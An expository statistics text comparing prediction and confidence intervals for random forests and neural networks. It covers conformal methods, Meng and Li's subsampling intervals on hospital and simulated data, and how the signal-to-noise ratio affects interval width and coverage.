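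Held-out errors cannot show how large errors will be where there are no data. In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues predicted the outcome of a case with extreme feature values and almost no training cases nearby. Its true mean was about −9, far below typical outcomes. A forest can only average outcomes it was trained on, so its prediction was much too high, and the out-of-bag and split conformal intervals had zero or near-zero coverage there.

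Ramosaj (2021), in *Interpretable Machines*, uses the average squared out-of-bag error as an estimate of the noise variance and builds the interval from a normal distribution. Ramosaj also proposes subtracting a correction for the limited number of trees, M:

(8/M) × [(largest prediction)² + σ̂²(1 + 4 log n)],

where σ̂² is the uncorrected estimate. The correction is an upper limit on the excess, not an estimate of it, and can be far too large. For 500 trees, 1,000 operations, a σ̂² of 461 and a largest prediction of 200 minutes, it comes to 851, more than the whole variance. If single trees vary around the forest's average with a variance of 100, averaging only 184 of them adds about 0.5.

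### Cross-conformal prediction and jackknife+

Training several networks avoids the need to set data aside. Cross-conformal prediction divides the data into, say, ten folds and trains ten networks, each without one fold. Every case then has an error from a network that did not train on it. At the extreme, each fold is a single case.

For 99 training cases, f̂₋ᵢ is the network trained without case i, and Rᵢ is its absolute error on that case. Cross-conformal prediction includes a possible outcome y in the 90% range for a new case x if |y − f̂₋ᵢ(x)| exceeds Rᵢ for fewer than 90 of the 99 training cases. This range can have gaps, whereas jackknife+, a method of Barber and colleagues, always gives a single interval. That interval runs from the 10th smallest value of f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ to the 90th smallest value of f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ. Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2021), in *Nested conformal prediction and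 quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods*, show that it always contains the cross-conformal range.

Both methods guarantee only 80% coverage at a nominal level of 90%, or in general 1 − 2α at a nominal level of 1 − α. Each comparison between the new case and case i is fair, because network f̂₋ᵢ was trained on neither. But different comparisons use different networks, so together they may not give a consistent ranking. For example, case A can have a larger error than B, B a larger error than C, and C a larger error than A.

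The weaker guarantee follows from treating the comparisons as a tournament. Each of the 100 cases, including the new one, plays every other case once, and the case with the larger error wins. The range misses the new outcome if the new case wins at least 90 of its 99 games. Suppose s cases win that many. They play s(s − 1)/2 games among themselves and so average (s − 1)/2 wins each in those games, which means at least one of them wins no more than that. With wins over all 100 − s other cases, its total would be at most (s − 1)/2 + 100 − s, which reaches 90 only if s is 19 or less. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the chance of a miss is at most 19%. This is a worst case, and actual coverage is usually close to the nominal level.

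Full conformal prediction restores the 90% guarantee without splitting the data, but it requires much more computation. For each possible outcome of the new case, it adds the case with that outcome to the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the new case's error is among the largest.

### Experiments with networks

In *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (2022), Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues compared these methods at a nominal level of 95%. They used ten tabular datasets and images of handwritten digits, where the task was to predict the angle of rotation.

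Contarino and colleagues first varied the network, trying 54 designs on each tabular dataset, with one to three layers, 5 to 100 units per layer and three kinds of nonlinear function. As the theory predicts, none of these choices had a significant effect on the coverage of split conformal intervals, but all of them affected the width. Networks with smaller test errors generally had narrower intervals, but the most accurate network did not give the narrowest intervals with correct coverage on any of the eleven datasets. The paper leaves the reason open. One possibility is that the typical error depends heavily on a few very large misses, while the width depends on the 95th percentile of the errors. With so many similar designs, the most accurate network and the one with the narrowest intervals could also differ by chance.

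They then took the best design for each dataset and ran every method ten times, with 100 test cases each time. The table averages their results over the eleven datasets. Widths are relative to the narrowest intervals that any method, including variants not shown, gave on the same dataset.

| Method | Networks trained | Average coverage | Lowest and highest coverage | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
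| Bootstrap | 1,000 | 97.9% | 95.0% to 100% | 1.33 |
| Split conformal | 1 | 94.5% | 91.9% to 96.1% | 1.39 |
| Cross-conformal, 5 folds | 5 | 96.5% | 93.9% to 98.7% | 1.15 |
| Cross-conformal, 20 folds | 20 | 96.6% | 94.2% to 99.6% | 1.13 |
| Full conformal | 10,001 | 94.9% | 93.9% to 96.3% | 1.16 |

The coverage of the bootstrap intervals is too high because they include the variance of the fit twice, once in the spread among the networks' predictions and once in the errors on left-out cases.

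Split conformal prediction needs by far the least computation and has nearly correct coverage, but its intervals are the widest on average. The relative increase in width was greatest on the yacht data, the smallest dataset, where a split left only 104 cases for training and the intervals were 6.38 wide, against 3.99 with 20 folds. On the power-plant data, with more than 9,000 cases, split conformal intervals were slightly narrower (16.1 against 17.3). Dataset size does not fully explain the difference, since split conformal intervals were much wider on the 10,000 digit images (30.5 against 20.5). Split conformal results also depend on one random split and one trained network. On the digit images, their width varied about six times as much between repetitions as with 20 folds.

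Cross-conformal coverage was mostly above 95%, well above the worst case. A likely reason is that the held-out errors come from single networks, while the final interval combines several networks whose mistakes partly cancel. Contarino and colleagues recommend 20 folds, or about five when training takes a lot of computation.

They also tried replacing the absolute error with an estimate of how common each error is, which allows for skewed errors. This narrowed the conformal intervals by 5.8% on average but sometimes lowered their coverage. The narrowest intervals for the concrete data covered only 89% of the true values.

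### Scaling the errors

Split conformal intervals have the same width for every case. The simplest way to change this is to divide each calibration error by an estimate ŝ(x) of the typical error for cases with those features. If q is the k-th smallest of the scaled errors |y − f̂(x)|/ŝ(x), the interval is

f̂(x) ± q × ŝ(x).

If q is 1.8, a routine operation with an ŝ of 10 minutes gets an interval of ±18 minutes, and a complex one with an ŝ of 30 minutes gets ±54 minutes. The rank argument also applies to the scaled errors, provided ŝ does not depend on the calibration cases. Statnett's best intervals were scaled this way.

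ŝ usually comes from a second model trained to predict the size of the first model's errors on the training set. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, argue that this weakens the method, because fitting has already made those errors small. Calibration can correct for this if all the errors shrink by the same factor. For example, if errors are typically 10 minutes for routine operations and 40 for complex ones on new cases, but only 1 and 4 on the training set, calibration makes q ten times as large and the interval widths are correct. But a network that fits nearly all the noise may leave training errors of 2 minutes for both kinds of operation, and the intervals for both will then have the same width whatever the value of q.

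Practitioners often add a constant γ to ŝ because the scaled error can become very large where ŝ is close to zero, but this makes the problem worse by making the interval widths more similar. With training errors of 1 and 4 minutes and a γ of 5, the intervals for complex operations are 9/6 = 1.5 times as wide as for routine ones, when they should be four times as wide. Romano and colleagues nevertheless found that adding a constant improved the results considerably. They also note that when the noise is constant, estimating ŝ only adds random variation and makes the intervals wider.

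Random forests can avoid the shrinkage of training errors by using out-of-bag errors, which are not shrunken. For networks, the variance can be fitted on a separate held-out set, as Jordahn and colleagues did, but this leaves less data for everything else.

### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues instead start from a model that already gives intervals of varying width, such as a quantile network or a quantile regression forest, and use the calibration set to correct them. After fitting a lower quantile q̂₁(x) and an upper quantile q̂₂(x) on the training set, they compute a score for each calibration case:

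E = max{q̂₁(x) − y, y − q̂₂(x)}.

This is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. If the outcome is inside, the score is negative and measures the distance to the nearer end. For an interval from 90 to 150 minutes, an operation of 160 minutes scores 10 and one of 130 minutes scores −20. Let Q be the k-th smallest score, with k as before. The new interval is

q̂₁(x) − Q to q̂₂(x) + Q.

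Every interval grows by 6 minutes at each end if Q is 6, and shrinks by 8 minutes at each end if Q is −8. The method can therefore correct both the narrow intervals typical of networks and the wide ones typical of forests. The new outcome lies inside its interval exactly when its score is at most Q, so the rank argument again guarantees 90% coverage. Coverage can be noticeably higher when many scores are equal, as with outcomes that are small counts.

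Romano and colleagues illustrated the difference with forests on simulated data that had outliers and noise of varying size. All three conformal methods covered 91% to 92% of outcomes. The average width was 2.91 with constant-width intervals, 2.86 with scaled errors and 1.99 with conformalized quantiles. On eleven real datasets, the quantile intervals were on average about 23% narrower than the scaled ones.

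The guarantee does not control how the misses divide between the two ends. Calibrating each end separately controls this split, but it made the networks' intervals 13% wider on average. Adding 6 minutes changes a short interval proportionally more than a long one, so another variation lets the correction differ between intervals. The network in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* (2019) outputs the two ends and a point between them. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary of the method, this point is the median, and calibration moves each end by the same percentage of its distance from the median.

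### Quantiles from out-of-bag trees

Conformalized quantile regression still has to hold the calibration data out of training. Gupta and colleagues avoid this for forests with a method they call QOOB, for "quantile out-of-bag". For each training case, they estimate the two quantiles from the trees grown without it and compute its score. They then combine the scores as in cross-conformal prediction.

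They tested it on 100 random subsets of each of six datasets, with 768 training cases, 100 trees and a nominal level of 90%. The table shows average interval widths. All the methods in it used forests, and their coverage was between 90% and 93%.

| Method | Concrete | Protein | Superconductors | Blog | Kernel | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, plain errors | 22.3 | 16.9 | 54.5 | 25.5 | 453 | 12,492 |
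| Eight folds, plain errors | 19.2 | 16.4 | 50.3 | 24.8 | 412 | 12,461 |
| Out-of-bag, plain errors | 18.7 | 16.4 | 49.3 | 24.8 | 403 | 12,358 |
| Out-of-bag, scaled errors | 18.7 | 14.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 353 | 11,500 |
| Split, quantiles | 21.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 12.2 | 295 | 7,468 |
| Out-of-bag, quantiles (QOOB) | 18.2 | 13.7 | 37.0 | 14.4 | 300 | 7,941 |

On the concrete data, nearly all of the gain comes from training on every case. On the blog data, which record how many comments posts receive, it comes from letting the interval width vary. Growing one forest and using its out-of-bag errors did at least as well as growing eight forests, with much less computation.

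QOOB had the narrowest intervals on three datasets, and the split version on the other three. With 100 trees, only about 37 can be used to estimate the quantiles for each training case, so QOOB can benefit more from a larger forest. With 400 trees, its intervals were almost as narrow as the split version's on the blog and news data, and narrower on the kernel data. When Gupta and colleagues reduced the training set to 100 cases or fewer, QOOB gave narrower intervals on all six datasets.

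Both quantile methods worked best when calibration started from roughly the 20% and 80% quantiles and moved them outwards, rather than starting from the 5% and 95% quantiles. A forest can estimate the inner quantiles from more of its neighbouring cases, whereas the outer ones depend on a few extreme outcomes.

QOOB's proven coverage is only 80%, the same as for jackknife+, and the proof requires drawing the number of trees at random from a binomial distribution. This draw simulates growing a forest on data that include the new case, then keeping only the trees whose samples miss it. In practice, Gupta and colleagues used a fixed number of trees. QOOB also predicts more slowly than the split version, because each new case needs a separate pair of quantiles for every training case.

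## A network and a forest compared on the same simulated and hospital data

Xuran Meng and Yi Li applied the same subsampling method to a network and a forest in *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, which appeared in May 2026 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Differences in interval width therefore don't come from using different interval methods. The intervals are confidence intervals for a mean, not prediction intervals, so their widths leave out the noise in individual outcomes.

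### Readmissions to intensive care

The hospital data cover 2,632 patients whom one hospital admitted to intensive care in 2014 and 2015. Of these, 1,156 (44%) were readmitted at least once. Meng and Li predicted each patient's probability of readmission and, separately, the expected number of readmissions from ten features: age, six blood tests, whether the patient came through the emergency department, and two measures of severity. They split the patients into fifths and predicted each fifth using models trained on the other four. For the probability, they trained 3,000 networks on random subsets of 979 of the 2,105 remaining patients. They then repeated the analysis with 46 features, adding more blood measurements and reasons for admission. The table shows the average widths of the 95% intervals.

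| Outcome | Features | Network | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of readmission | 10 | 0.123 | 0.225 |
| Number of readmissions | 10 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Probability of readmission | 46 | 0.306 | 0.161 |
| Number of readmissions | 46 | 0.261 | 0.274 |

With ten features, the network's intervals were about half as wide as the forest's, but with 46, its intervals for the probability were nearly twice as wide. Both models had an AUC of 0.84 for readmission with either set of features. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not. The 36 extra features made the network's intervals 2.5 times as wide but seem to have added little information, since the AUC did not rise.

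The AUC depends only on how a model ranks the patients, so the two models can have equal AUCs and still differ in how well they estimate the probabilities. For example, moving every patient's predicted risk halfway towards the average would leave a model's AUC unchanged but bias its probabilities.

Nobody can check the coverage of these intervals directly, because whether a patient returns does not show whether the true probability was between 0.30 and 0.42. Only averages over groups of patients can be compared with the data. Meng and Li provide the numbers for one such comparison. They applied the network to a second hospital, where only 111 of 2,289 patients returned. The network predicted a probability above 50% for 92% of the patients who returned (about 102) and for 10% of those who did not (about 218). Only 32% of these 320 patients returned, so their predicted probabilities were clearly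 too high on average. Narrower intervals around the same predictions would have missed the true probabilities more often.

The difference in width may not matter for a single patient. Patients at the first hospital averaged about 0.5 readmissions each. An interval of average width centered on an estimate of 0.5 runs from 0.44 to 0.56 for the network and from 0.36 to 0.64 for the forest. If readmissions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the 95% prediction interval for a patient's number of readmissions is 0 to 2 for every mean in either range.

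The widths also differed between patients, which Meng and Li describe as heteroskedasticity, although the widths do not measure noise. Some of the variation arises because the method computes standard errors for the log-odds and then converts the interval to probabilities. A standard error of 0.3 gives an interval 29 percentage points wide around a probability of 50% but only 6 points wide around 5%. Some also comes from unusual patients. Of the five patients with the widest network intervals, two had extreme glucose levels and three had extreme white blood cell counts. Meng and Li consider this widening desirable and warn that forests may be overconfident about such patients, but they could not test whether they are without knowing the true probabilities.

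### Simulations with known means

In simulated data the true means are known, so coverage can be measured. Meng and Li drew ten independent, normally distributed features, of which only three affected the outcome, through the function

g(x) = x₁ + 0.25x₂² + 0.1 arctan(0.5x₃ − 0.3).

For yes/no outcomes, g is the log-odds of a yes. For counts, the mean is log(1 + eᵍ). They generated 300 training sets of 400 or 700 cases, trained 1,400 networks on random subsets of each, and checked the intervals at 80 fixed test points. They gave forests the same task. In a further set of simulations, they halved the standard deviation of the features from 1 to 0.5 and changed the function to

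g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂² + 0.1 arctan(x₃ − 0.3).

The table shows the average widths of nominal 95% intervals, with their coverage in brackets. Widths are on the scale of the probability or the expected count.

| Outcome | Cases (subset) | Network, SD 1 | Forest, SD 1 | Network, SD 0.5 | Forest, SD 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 400 (121) | 0.46 (91.7%) | 0.28 (89.1%) | 0.32 (93.8%) | 0.28 (84.9%) |
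| Yes/no | 400 (163) | 0.43 (94.0%) | 0.31 (91.1%) | 0.30 (93.9%) | 0.31 (87.6%) |
| Yes/no | 400 (220) | 0.39 (94.6%) | 0.35 (93.0%) | 0.28 (93.8%) | 0.34 (90.8%) |
| Yes/no | 700 (189) | 0.31 (93.6%) | 0.25 (89.1%) | 0.22 (93.3%) | 0.24 (84.8%) |
| Yes/no | 700 (262) | 0.28 (93.9%) | 0.27 (91.8%) | 0.21 (90.4%) | 0.27 (88.5%) |
| Yes/no | 700 (364) | 0.26 (93.5%) | 0.31 (94.2%) | 0.19 (90.0%) | 0.31 (91.3%) |
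| Count | 400 (121) | 0.86 (88.6%) | 0.60 (92.4%) | 0.80 (90.8%) | 0.62 (91.2%) |
| Count | 400 (163) | 0.95 (91.9%) | 0.68 (93.7%) | 0.82 (93.3%) | 0.71 (93.3%) |
| Count | 400 (220) | 1.02 (94.3%) | 0.79 (94.6%) | 0.81 (95.0%) | 0.84 (93.4%) |
| Count | 700 (189) | 0.67 (90.7%) | 0.52 (92.8%) | 0.59 (92.3%) | 0.54 (91.4%) |
| Count | 700 (262) | 0.71 (93.2%) | 0.59 (94.2%) | 0.59 (94.1%) | 0.63 (93.2%) |
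| Count | 700 (364) | 0.72 (94.5%) | 0.69 (94.3%) | 0.58 (93.4%) | 0.73 (94.1%) |

Neither model has narrower intervals in every setting. For yes/no outcomes and features with a standard deviation of 1, the forest's intervals are narrower with 400 training cases, but the network's are narrower with 700 cases and the largest subsets. Changing only the subset size can also change which model has the narrower intervals. With 400 cases and a standard deviation of 0.5, the forest's intervals are narrower than the network's for subsets of 121 and wider for subsets of 220.

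The reversal happens because larger subsets have opposite effects on the two models. A network trained on more cases varies less, so its intervals for yes/no outcomes shrink. The forest's intervals widen, probably because trees can make more splits with larger subsets, which lowers their bias but makes their predictions follow individual cases more closely.

The network's intervals for counts also widen with the subset size when the standard deviation is 1, but for a different reason. With 400 training cases, the standard error on the log scale stays almost constant, at 0.36 for the smallest subsets and 0.35 for the largest, but the average bias changes from −0.32 to −0.14. This raises the predicted counts by a factor of about e^0.18 = 1.20, and the interval widths grow with them, from 0.86 to 1.02. The intervals for the smallest subsets are narrower because the predictions are too low, and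 they cover only 88.6% of the true means.

### How bias lowers coverage

The standard errors are accurate. For yes/no outcomes with 400 cases, subsets of 121 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the forest's predictions had an actual standard deviation of 0.32 across training sets, equal to the estimated standard error. The network's predictions had an actual standard deviation of 0.42 and an estimated standard error of 0.43. Yet the forest's intervals covered 84.9% of the true means, while the network's covered 93.8%.

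A short calculation, which Meng and Li do not make, shows that bias can account for the gap. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, but the errors also include bias. If the errors are roughly normal and centred on zero, coverage is the chance that a standard normal variable lies within

1.96 × (standard error / total spread of the errors).

In the paper's tables, the spread in brackets after the average bias is 0.46 for the forest and 0.45 for the network. The caption's only description is the standard deviation "across test points", so the spread may or may not include the variation between training sets. Calculating the network's mean squared error in two ways shows that it does. The average bias of 0.07 and its spread of 0.45 give 0.07² + 0.45² = 0.207. The average absolute error of 0.36 and its spread of 0.28 give 0.36² + 0.28² = 0.208. These results would not normally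 agree if the spreads described errors already averaged over the training sets. The spreads must therefore describe individual errors, which means they include both the variance of the fit and the differences in bias between test points.

The next table applies the formula to yes/no outcomes.

| Cases (subset) | SD of features | Model | Standard error | Total spread | Calculated coverage | Reported coverage |
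|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (121) | 0.5 | Forest | 0.32 | 0.46 | 83% | 84.9% |
| 400 (121) | 0.5 | Network | 0.43 | 0.45 | 94% | 93.8% |
| 400 (121) | 1 | Forest | 0.33 | 0.39 | 90% | 89.1% |
| 400 (121) | 1 | Network | 0.66 | 0.72 | 93% | 91.7% |
| 700 (364) | 0.5 | Forest | 0.37 | 0.42 | 92% | 91.3% |
| 700 (364) | 0.5 | Network | 0.23 | 0.29 | 88% | 90.0% |
| 700 (364) | 1 | Forest | 0.37 | 0.37 | 95% | 94.2% |
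| 700 (364) | 1 | Network | 0.31 | 0.33 | 93% | 93.5% |

All eight results from the formula are within about two percentage points of the reported coverage. The formula is less accurate where standard errors and biases differ greatly between test points. For networks with five hidden layers, it gives about 93%, but the actual coverage is 83%.

In the first two rows, the models are equally accurate, with an average absolute error of 0.36 on the log-odds scale. Subtracting the variance of the fit from the squared total spread and taking the square root gives a typical bias of about √(0.46² − 0.32²) = 0.33 for the forest and 0.16 for the network. The forest's biases almost cancel across the test points, so its average bias is only 0.02, but each interval is still centred in the wrong place. Both models would need intervals about 1.8 wide to cover 95% of the true log-odds, but the forest's were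 1.25 wide and the network's 1.69. The forest's intervals are narrower only because its standard error leaves out more of the error, so their narrowness is not an advantage.

With features at a standard deviation of 1, the forest's narrower intervals reflect better predictions. Its average absolute error was 0.31, compared with 0.57 for the network. If both models' intervals were widened to 95% coverage, the forest's would still be narrower, at about 1.5 on the log-odds scale compared with 2.8 for the network. For counts with the same cases and subsets, the forest had narrower intervals and higher coverage, so it is preferable without any adjustment.

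### Stronger signal or smaller inputs?

Meng and Li say that the simulations with a standard deviation of 0.5 have a "weaker noise component and stronger signal component". They conclude that networks estimate more efficiently when the signal is strong, while forests are more robust when the data are scarce or noisy. The widths seem to fit this explanation, since the network's intervals for yes/no outcomes became 25% to 30% narrower while the forest's hardly changed.

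But the signal did not become stronger. Write each feature in the second function as x = z/2, where z has a standard deviation of 1. Then

2x₁ + x₂² + 0.1 arctan(x₃ − 0.3) = z₁ + 0.25z₂² + 0.1 arctan(0.5z₃ − 0.3).

The change amounts to recording every feature in units twice as large, so this is still the original function of the original features. The true means have the same distribution as before, and so does the noise, because in these models the mean determines the variance of the outcome. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore unchanged.

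Rescaling does not affect a forest, so its interval widths for yes/no outcomes changed by at most 0.01. Its coverage should not have changed either, but it fell by two to four percentage points, probably because the simulations used different random draws of the 80 test points, some of them harder to predict. Different test points would not explain the network's narrower intervals, because with 400 cases and subsets of 121, the network's average absolute error fell from 0.57 to 0.36 while the forest's rose from 0.31 to 0.36.

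Input scale does affect the network. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, so halving the feature halves each change in the weight. Because the weight then multiplies a feature half as large, each training step changes the weighted sum by only about a quarter as much, which slows training. Weight decay adds to the effect, because the network needs first-layer weights twice as large to represent the same function. Both effects make the fit smoother and less variable between training sets.

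Other studies also find that networks are more sensitive than forests to the scale of the features. *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning* (Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 kinds of model on 16 datasets with and without rescaling. On wine quality, standardizing the features raised the share of variance that a network explained from 25% to 39%, while a forest explained 50% either way. On a task of classifying dry beans, the network's accuracy rose from 30% to 93%, and the forest's stayed at 92%. Pinheiro and colleagues measured accuracy, not interval width, and their features differed in scale from one another, whereas Meng and Li shrank all their features by the same factor. Standardizing the features before training would have made Meng and Li's two sets of simulations practically identical for the network as well.

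### What else changes the network's intervals

Changing only how the network is trained can make its intervals wider than the forest's instead of narrower. Meng and Li varied one setting at a time, using 700 cases with yes/no outcomes. The table shows the results for subsets of 364 cases. The standard network trains for 500 passes through the data, with a dropout rate of 10% and a weight decay of 0.02. Errors are average absolute errors on the log-odds scale.

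| Model | Error | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.30 | 94.2% | 0.31 |
| Network, standard | 0.26 | 93.5% | 0.26 |
| Network, features halved | 0.22 | 90.0% | 0.19 |
| Network, 300 passes | 0.24 | 90.0% | 0.22 |
| Network, 700 passes | 0.28 | 94.5% | 0.29 |
| Network, 50% dropout | 0.25 | 86.1% | 0.21 |
| Network, weight decay 0.002 | 0.46 | 93.8% | 0.41 |
| Network, five hidden layers of 30 units | 0.72 | 82.7% | 0.51 |

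Shorter training has much the same effect as halving the features, as expected from the gradient argument. With weaker weight decay, the network's intervals become wider than the forest's. The network with five hidden layers has the lowest coverage of all, even though its intervals are the widest.

The three most accurate networks in the table have coverage of 90% or less. Their stronger smoothing reduces variance but adds bias, which helps the predictions but not the coverage. Tuning a network for accuracy can therefore make its confidence intervals worse. Ghosal, Meng and Li (2026) build this conflict into a theory for survival times in *Beyond Consistency*. Their proof requires a network more flexible than the one that would predict best, so that bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error. The subsets must also be neither too small, which leaves too much bias, nor too large,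 which makes the joint effects of several cases too strong.

Changing the interval method for the same kind of network can matter more than switching from a network to a forest. With 700 cases and yes/no outcomes, Meng and Li also tried four alternatives to subsampling. A deep ensemble gave intervals 0.41 wide with 96.8% coverage, and an ordinary bootstrap gave almost the same result. HulC, which fits models to separate parts of the data and takes the range of their predictions, gave intervals 0.67 wide with 94.9% coverage. A Bayesian network gave intervals 0.31 wide, but they covered only 65.7% of the true means. The subsampled networks had the narrowest intervals, at 0.26, partly because their averaged predictions varied less across training sets, with a standard deviation of 0.31 compared with 0.47 for the deep ensemble.

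The number of irrelevant features has a large effect too. Meng and Li repeated the simulations with 7, 10 and 20 features, only three of which affected the outcome. With 700 cases, subsets of 262 and yes/no outcomes, the network's intervals were 0.23, 0.28 and 0.45 wide, with coverage of 93.5%, 93.9% and 92.1%. With 400 cases and subsets of 121, coverage fell from 93.3% with 7 features to 87.5% with 20. More data largely offset these effects. With 2,000 cases, 20 features and subsets of about 930, the intervals were 0.32 wide and had 95.2% coverage.

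Irrelevant features change neither the true means nor the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is again constant. They give the network more ways to fit the noise in its training cases. The network may also have fitted more noise in the hospital data, where 36 extra features widened its intervals without improving its AUC. The forest's intervals for the probability instead narrowed from 0.225 to 0.161, possibly because more of its splits fell on uninformative features. Such splits would make the trees differ more from one another and pull their average towards the overall readmission rate, so the intervals would be narrower but more biased. Meng and Li did not run forests with 7 or 20 features, so their simulations cannot test this explanation.

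### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment to test whether a stronger signal favours networks has to vary only the signal-to-noise ratio. Yes/no outcomes are unsuitable because their noise variance, p(1 − p), changes with the mean. A better design would add normal noise to a fixed function of standardized features and set the noise variance to give signal-to-noise ratios of, say, 0.25, 1 and 4. Both models would train on the same datasets, with settings chosen by the same rule, and predict the same test points.

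The results for each run should list bias, variance and coverage separately, and widths should be compared only after adjusting both models' intervals to the same coverage. Repeating the runs with the feature values halved, without standardizing them again, would measure the effect of input scale. Meng and Li's explanation is right if the network's intervals narrow relative to the forest's as the noise falls with the scale held fixed, and wrong if they narrow only when the feature values are halved.

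## How the signal-to-noise ratio changes width and coverage

In *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, Meng and Li conclude that forests suit noisy data and networks suit clean data, but their second setting only rescaled the features and left the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Whether the claim holds depends partly on the kind of interval. The choice of model hardly affects the width of prediction intervals in noisy data but can affect it greatly in clean data.

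### The same model errors under different noise

A prediction interval has to allow for the noise variance and for the model error, meaning the variance of the fit plus the squared bias. If the total error is normal, a 95% interval has a width of

2 × 1.96 × √(noise variance + model error).

Take two models with model errors of 0.04 and 0.16, and suppose for now that these errors do not depend on the noise.

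| Noise variance | Width with model error 0.04 | Width with model error 0.16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.22 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 84% |

Confidence intervals exclude the noise, so if the model errors consist entirely of variance, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.78 wide for one model and 1.57 for the other at both noise levels. Someone who compared only the prediction intervals in the noisy data might think the two models are about equally good, although one has four times the model error of the other.

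The noise level also determines which omitted sources of error lower coverage most. For the less accurate model, intervals that allow for noise but not model error cover 93% of outcomes at a noise variance of 1 but only 37% at 0.01. Intervals from refitting alone do worse when noise is high. For the more accurate model, they cover 30% of outcomes at a noise variance of 1 and 92% at 0.01.

### How noise changes the model error

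Noise makes models less accurate, and Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) measured by how much in *When do Random Forests work?* In one simulation, they used a variant of the Friedman 1 problem with five features and 200 training cases. They compared forests that consider one random feature at each split with bagging, which considers all five, and averaged the results over 500 training sets.

Outcomes in the table are scaled so that the true mean has a variance of 1. The last two columns, calculated from the published errors, show the width that a 95% prediction interval needs and the coverage that 95% confidence intervals would have if their standard errors were accurate. The coverage formula is the same one used earlier for Meng and Li's simulations.

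| Signal-to-noise ratio | Model | Noise variance | Squared bias | Variance of the fit | Prediction interval width | Confidence interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Forest | 20.3 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 18.3 | 94% |
| 0.05 | Bagging | 20.3 | 0.05 | 2.41 | 18.7 | 95% |
| 1 | Forest | 1.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 4.37 | 77% |
| 1 | Bagging | 1.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 4.38 | 91% |
| 6 | Forest | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2.35 | 56% |
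| 6 | Bagging | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2.15 | 81% |

Between the noisiest and the cleanest data, the forest's variance falls by a factor of 46, but its squared bias rises slightly. Squared bias makes up 8% of the forest's model error at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05 and 84% at a ratio of 6. Because the standard error shrinks while the bias remains, the coverage of the confidence intervals falls from 94% to 56%. This supports half of Meng and Li's claim, since a forest's confidence intervals are more trustworthy in noisy data than in clean. It does not show that a network's intervals would be better in either case.

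Out-of-bag errors include the forest's bias, so prediction intervals built from them can have the right marginal coverage at any noise level. But their coverage for particular cases can depend on the signal-to-noise ratio. For cases where the forest's bias is twice its typical size, the 95% interval still covers about 95% of outcomes at a ratio of 0.05, because the bias is tiny compared with the noise. At a ratio of 6, it covers about 80%.

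Zhang and colleagues found a local failure of this kind in simulations where the true mean has a sharp peak. The peak's neighbours all have lower means, so the forest's prediction there is too low. Out-of-bag, split conformal and quantile regression forest intervals all covered too few outcomes at the peak. The simulations varied the kind of noise but not its level, so they cannot show how much worse the problem becomes in cleaner data.

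### Random feature choice as shrinkage

The usual case for forests in noisy data comes from Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*. They argue that considering only some of the features at each split works like a penalty on complexity. Their measure of complexity is the degrees of freedom,

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ),

where σ² is the noise variance and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for training case i. The covariance shows how closely each prediction follows that case's own outcome. A model that always predicts the average has one degree of freedom, and a linear regression with p coefficients has p. On average, the squared error on new outcomes for the same cases exceeds the training error by 2σ² × df/n, so each degree of freedom costs more when the noise is large.

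Mentch and Zhou estimated the degrees of freedom of forests that considered 10%, 33%, 67% or all of the features at each split. In all four of their simulated settings, forests that considered more features at each split had more degrees of freedom, given the same maximum number of leaves per tree.

Random feature choice provably shrinks the coefficients of linear models. Suppose we average many linear regressions, each using m features chosen at random from p uncorrelated ones. Each feature has its ordinary coefficient in a fraction m/p of the regressions and a coefficient of zero in the rest, so its average coefficient is m/p times the ordinary one. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients much as weight decay does in a network, gives the same result with a penalty of (p − m)/m. With 10 of 30 features, each coefficient shrinks to a third of its ordinary value, and the equivalent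 penalty is 2.

Shrinking a coefficient estimate can reduce its error when the noise is high but increase it when the noise is low. Suppose the true coefficient is 1. If the ordinary estimate has a variance of 2, shrinking it to a third of its value gives a squared bias of 0.44 and a variance of 0.22, so the mean squared error falls from 2 to 0.67. If the ordinary estimate's variance is only 0.02, the same shrinkage raises the error from 0.02 to 0.45.

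The proof does not cover forests. A tree picks the best split among the features it may consider, so the effects of strong features should shrink less than those of weak ones. But Mentch and Zhou's simulations are consistent with the idea. They compared bagging with forests that considered a third of the features at each split, using ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. The forests predicted better than bagging at low ratios but lost that advantage at high ones, and the share of features that gave the best predictions rose with the ratio. When they added artificial noise to 15 real datasets, the forests' advantage over bagging grew on nearly all of them.

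They suggest that forests do well in practice because real data are usually noisy, and cite an argument by Hastie and colleagues that signal-to-noise ratios of 5 or 6 are extremely rare. But engineering data can be much less noisy. Wong-Toi and colleagues reached a squared error of 0.03 on power-plant data, which implies a ratio above 30 if the outcomes had a variance of 1.

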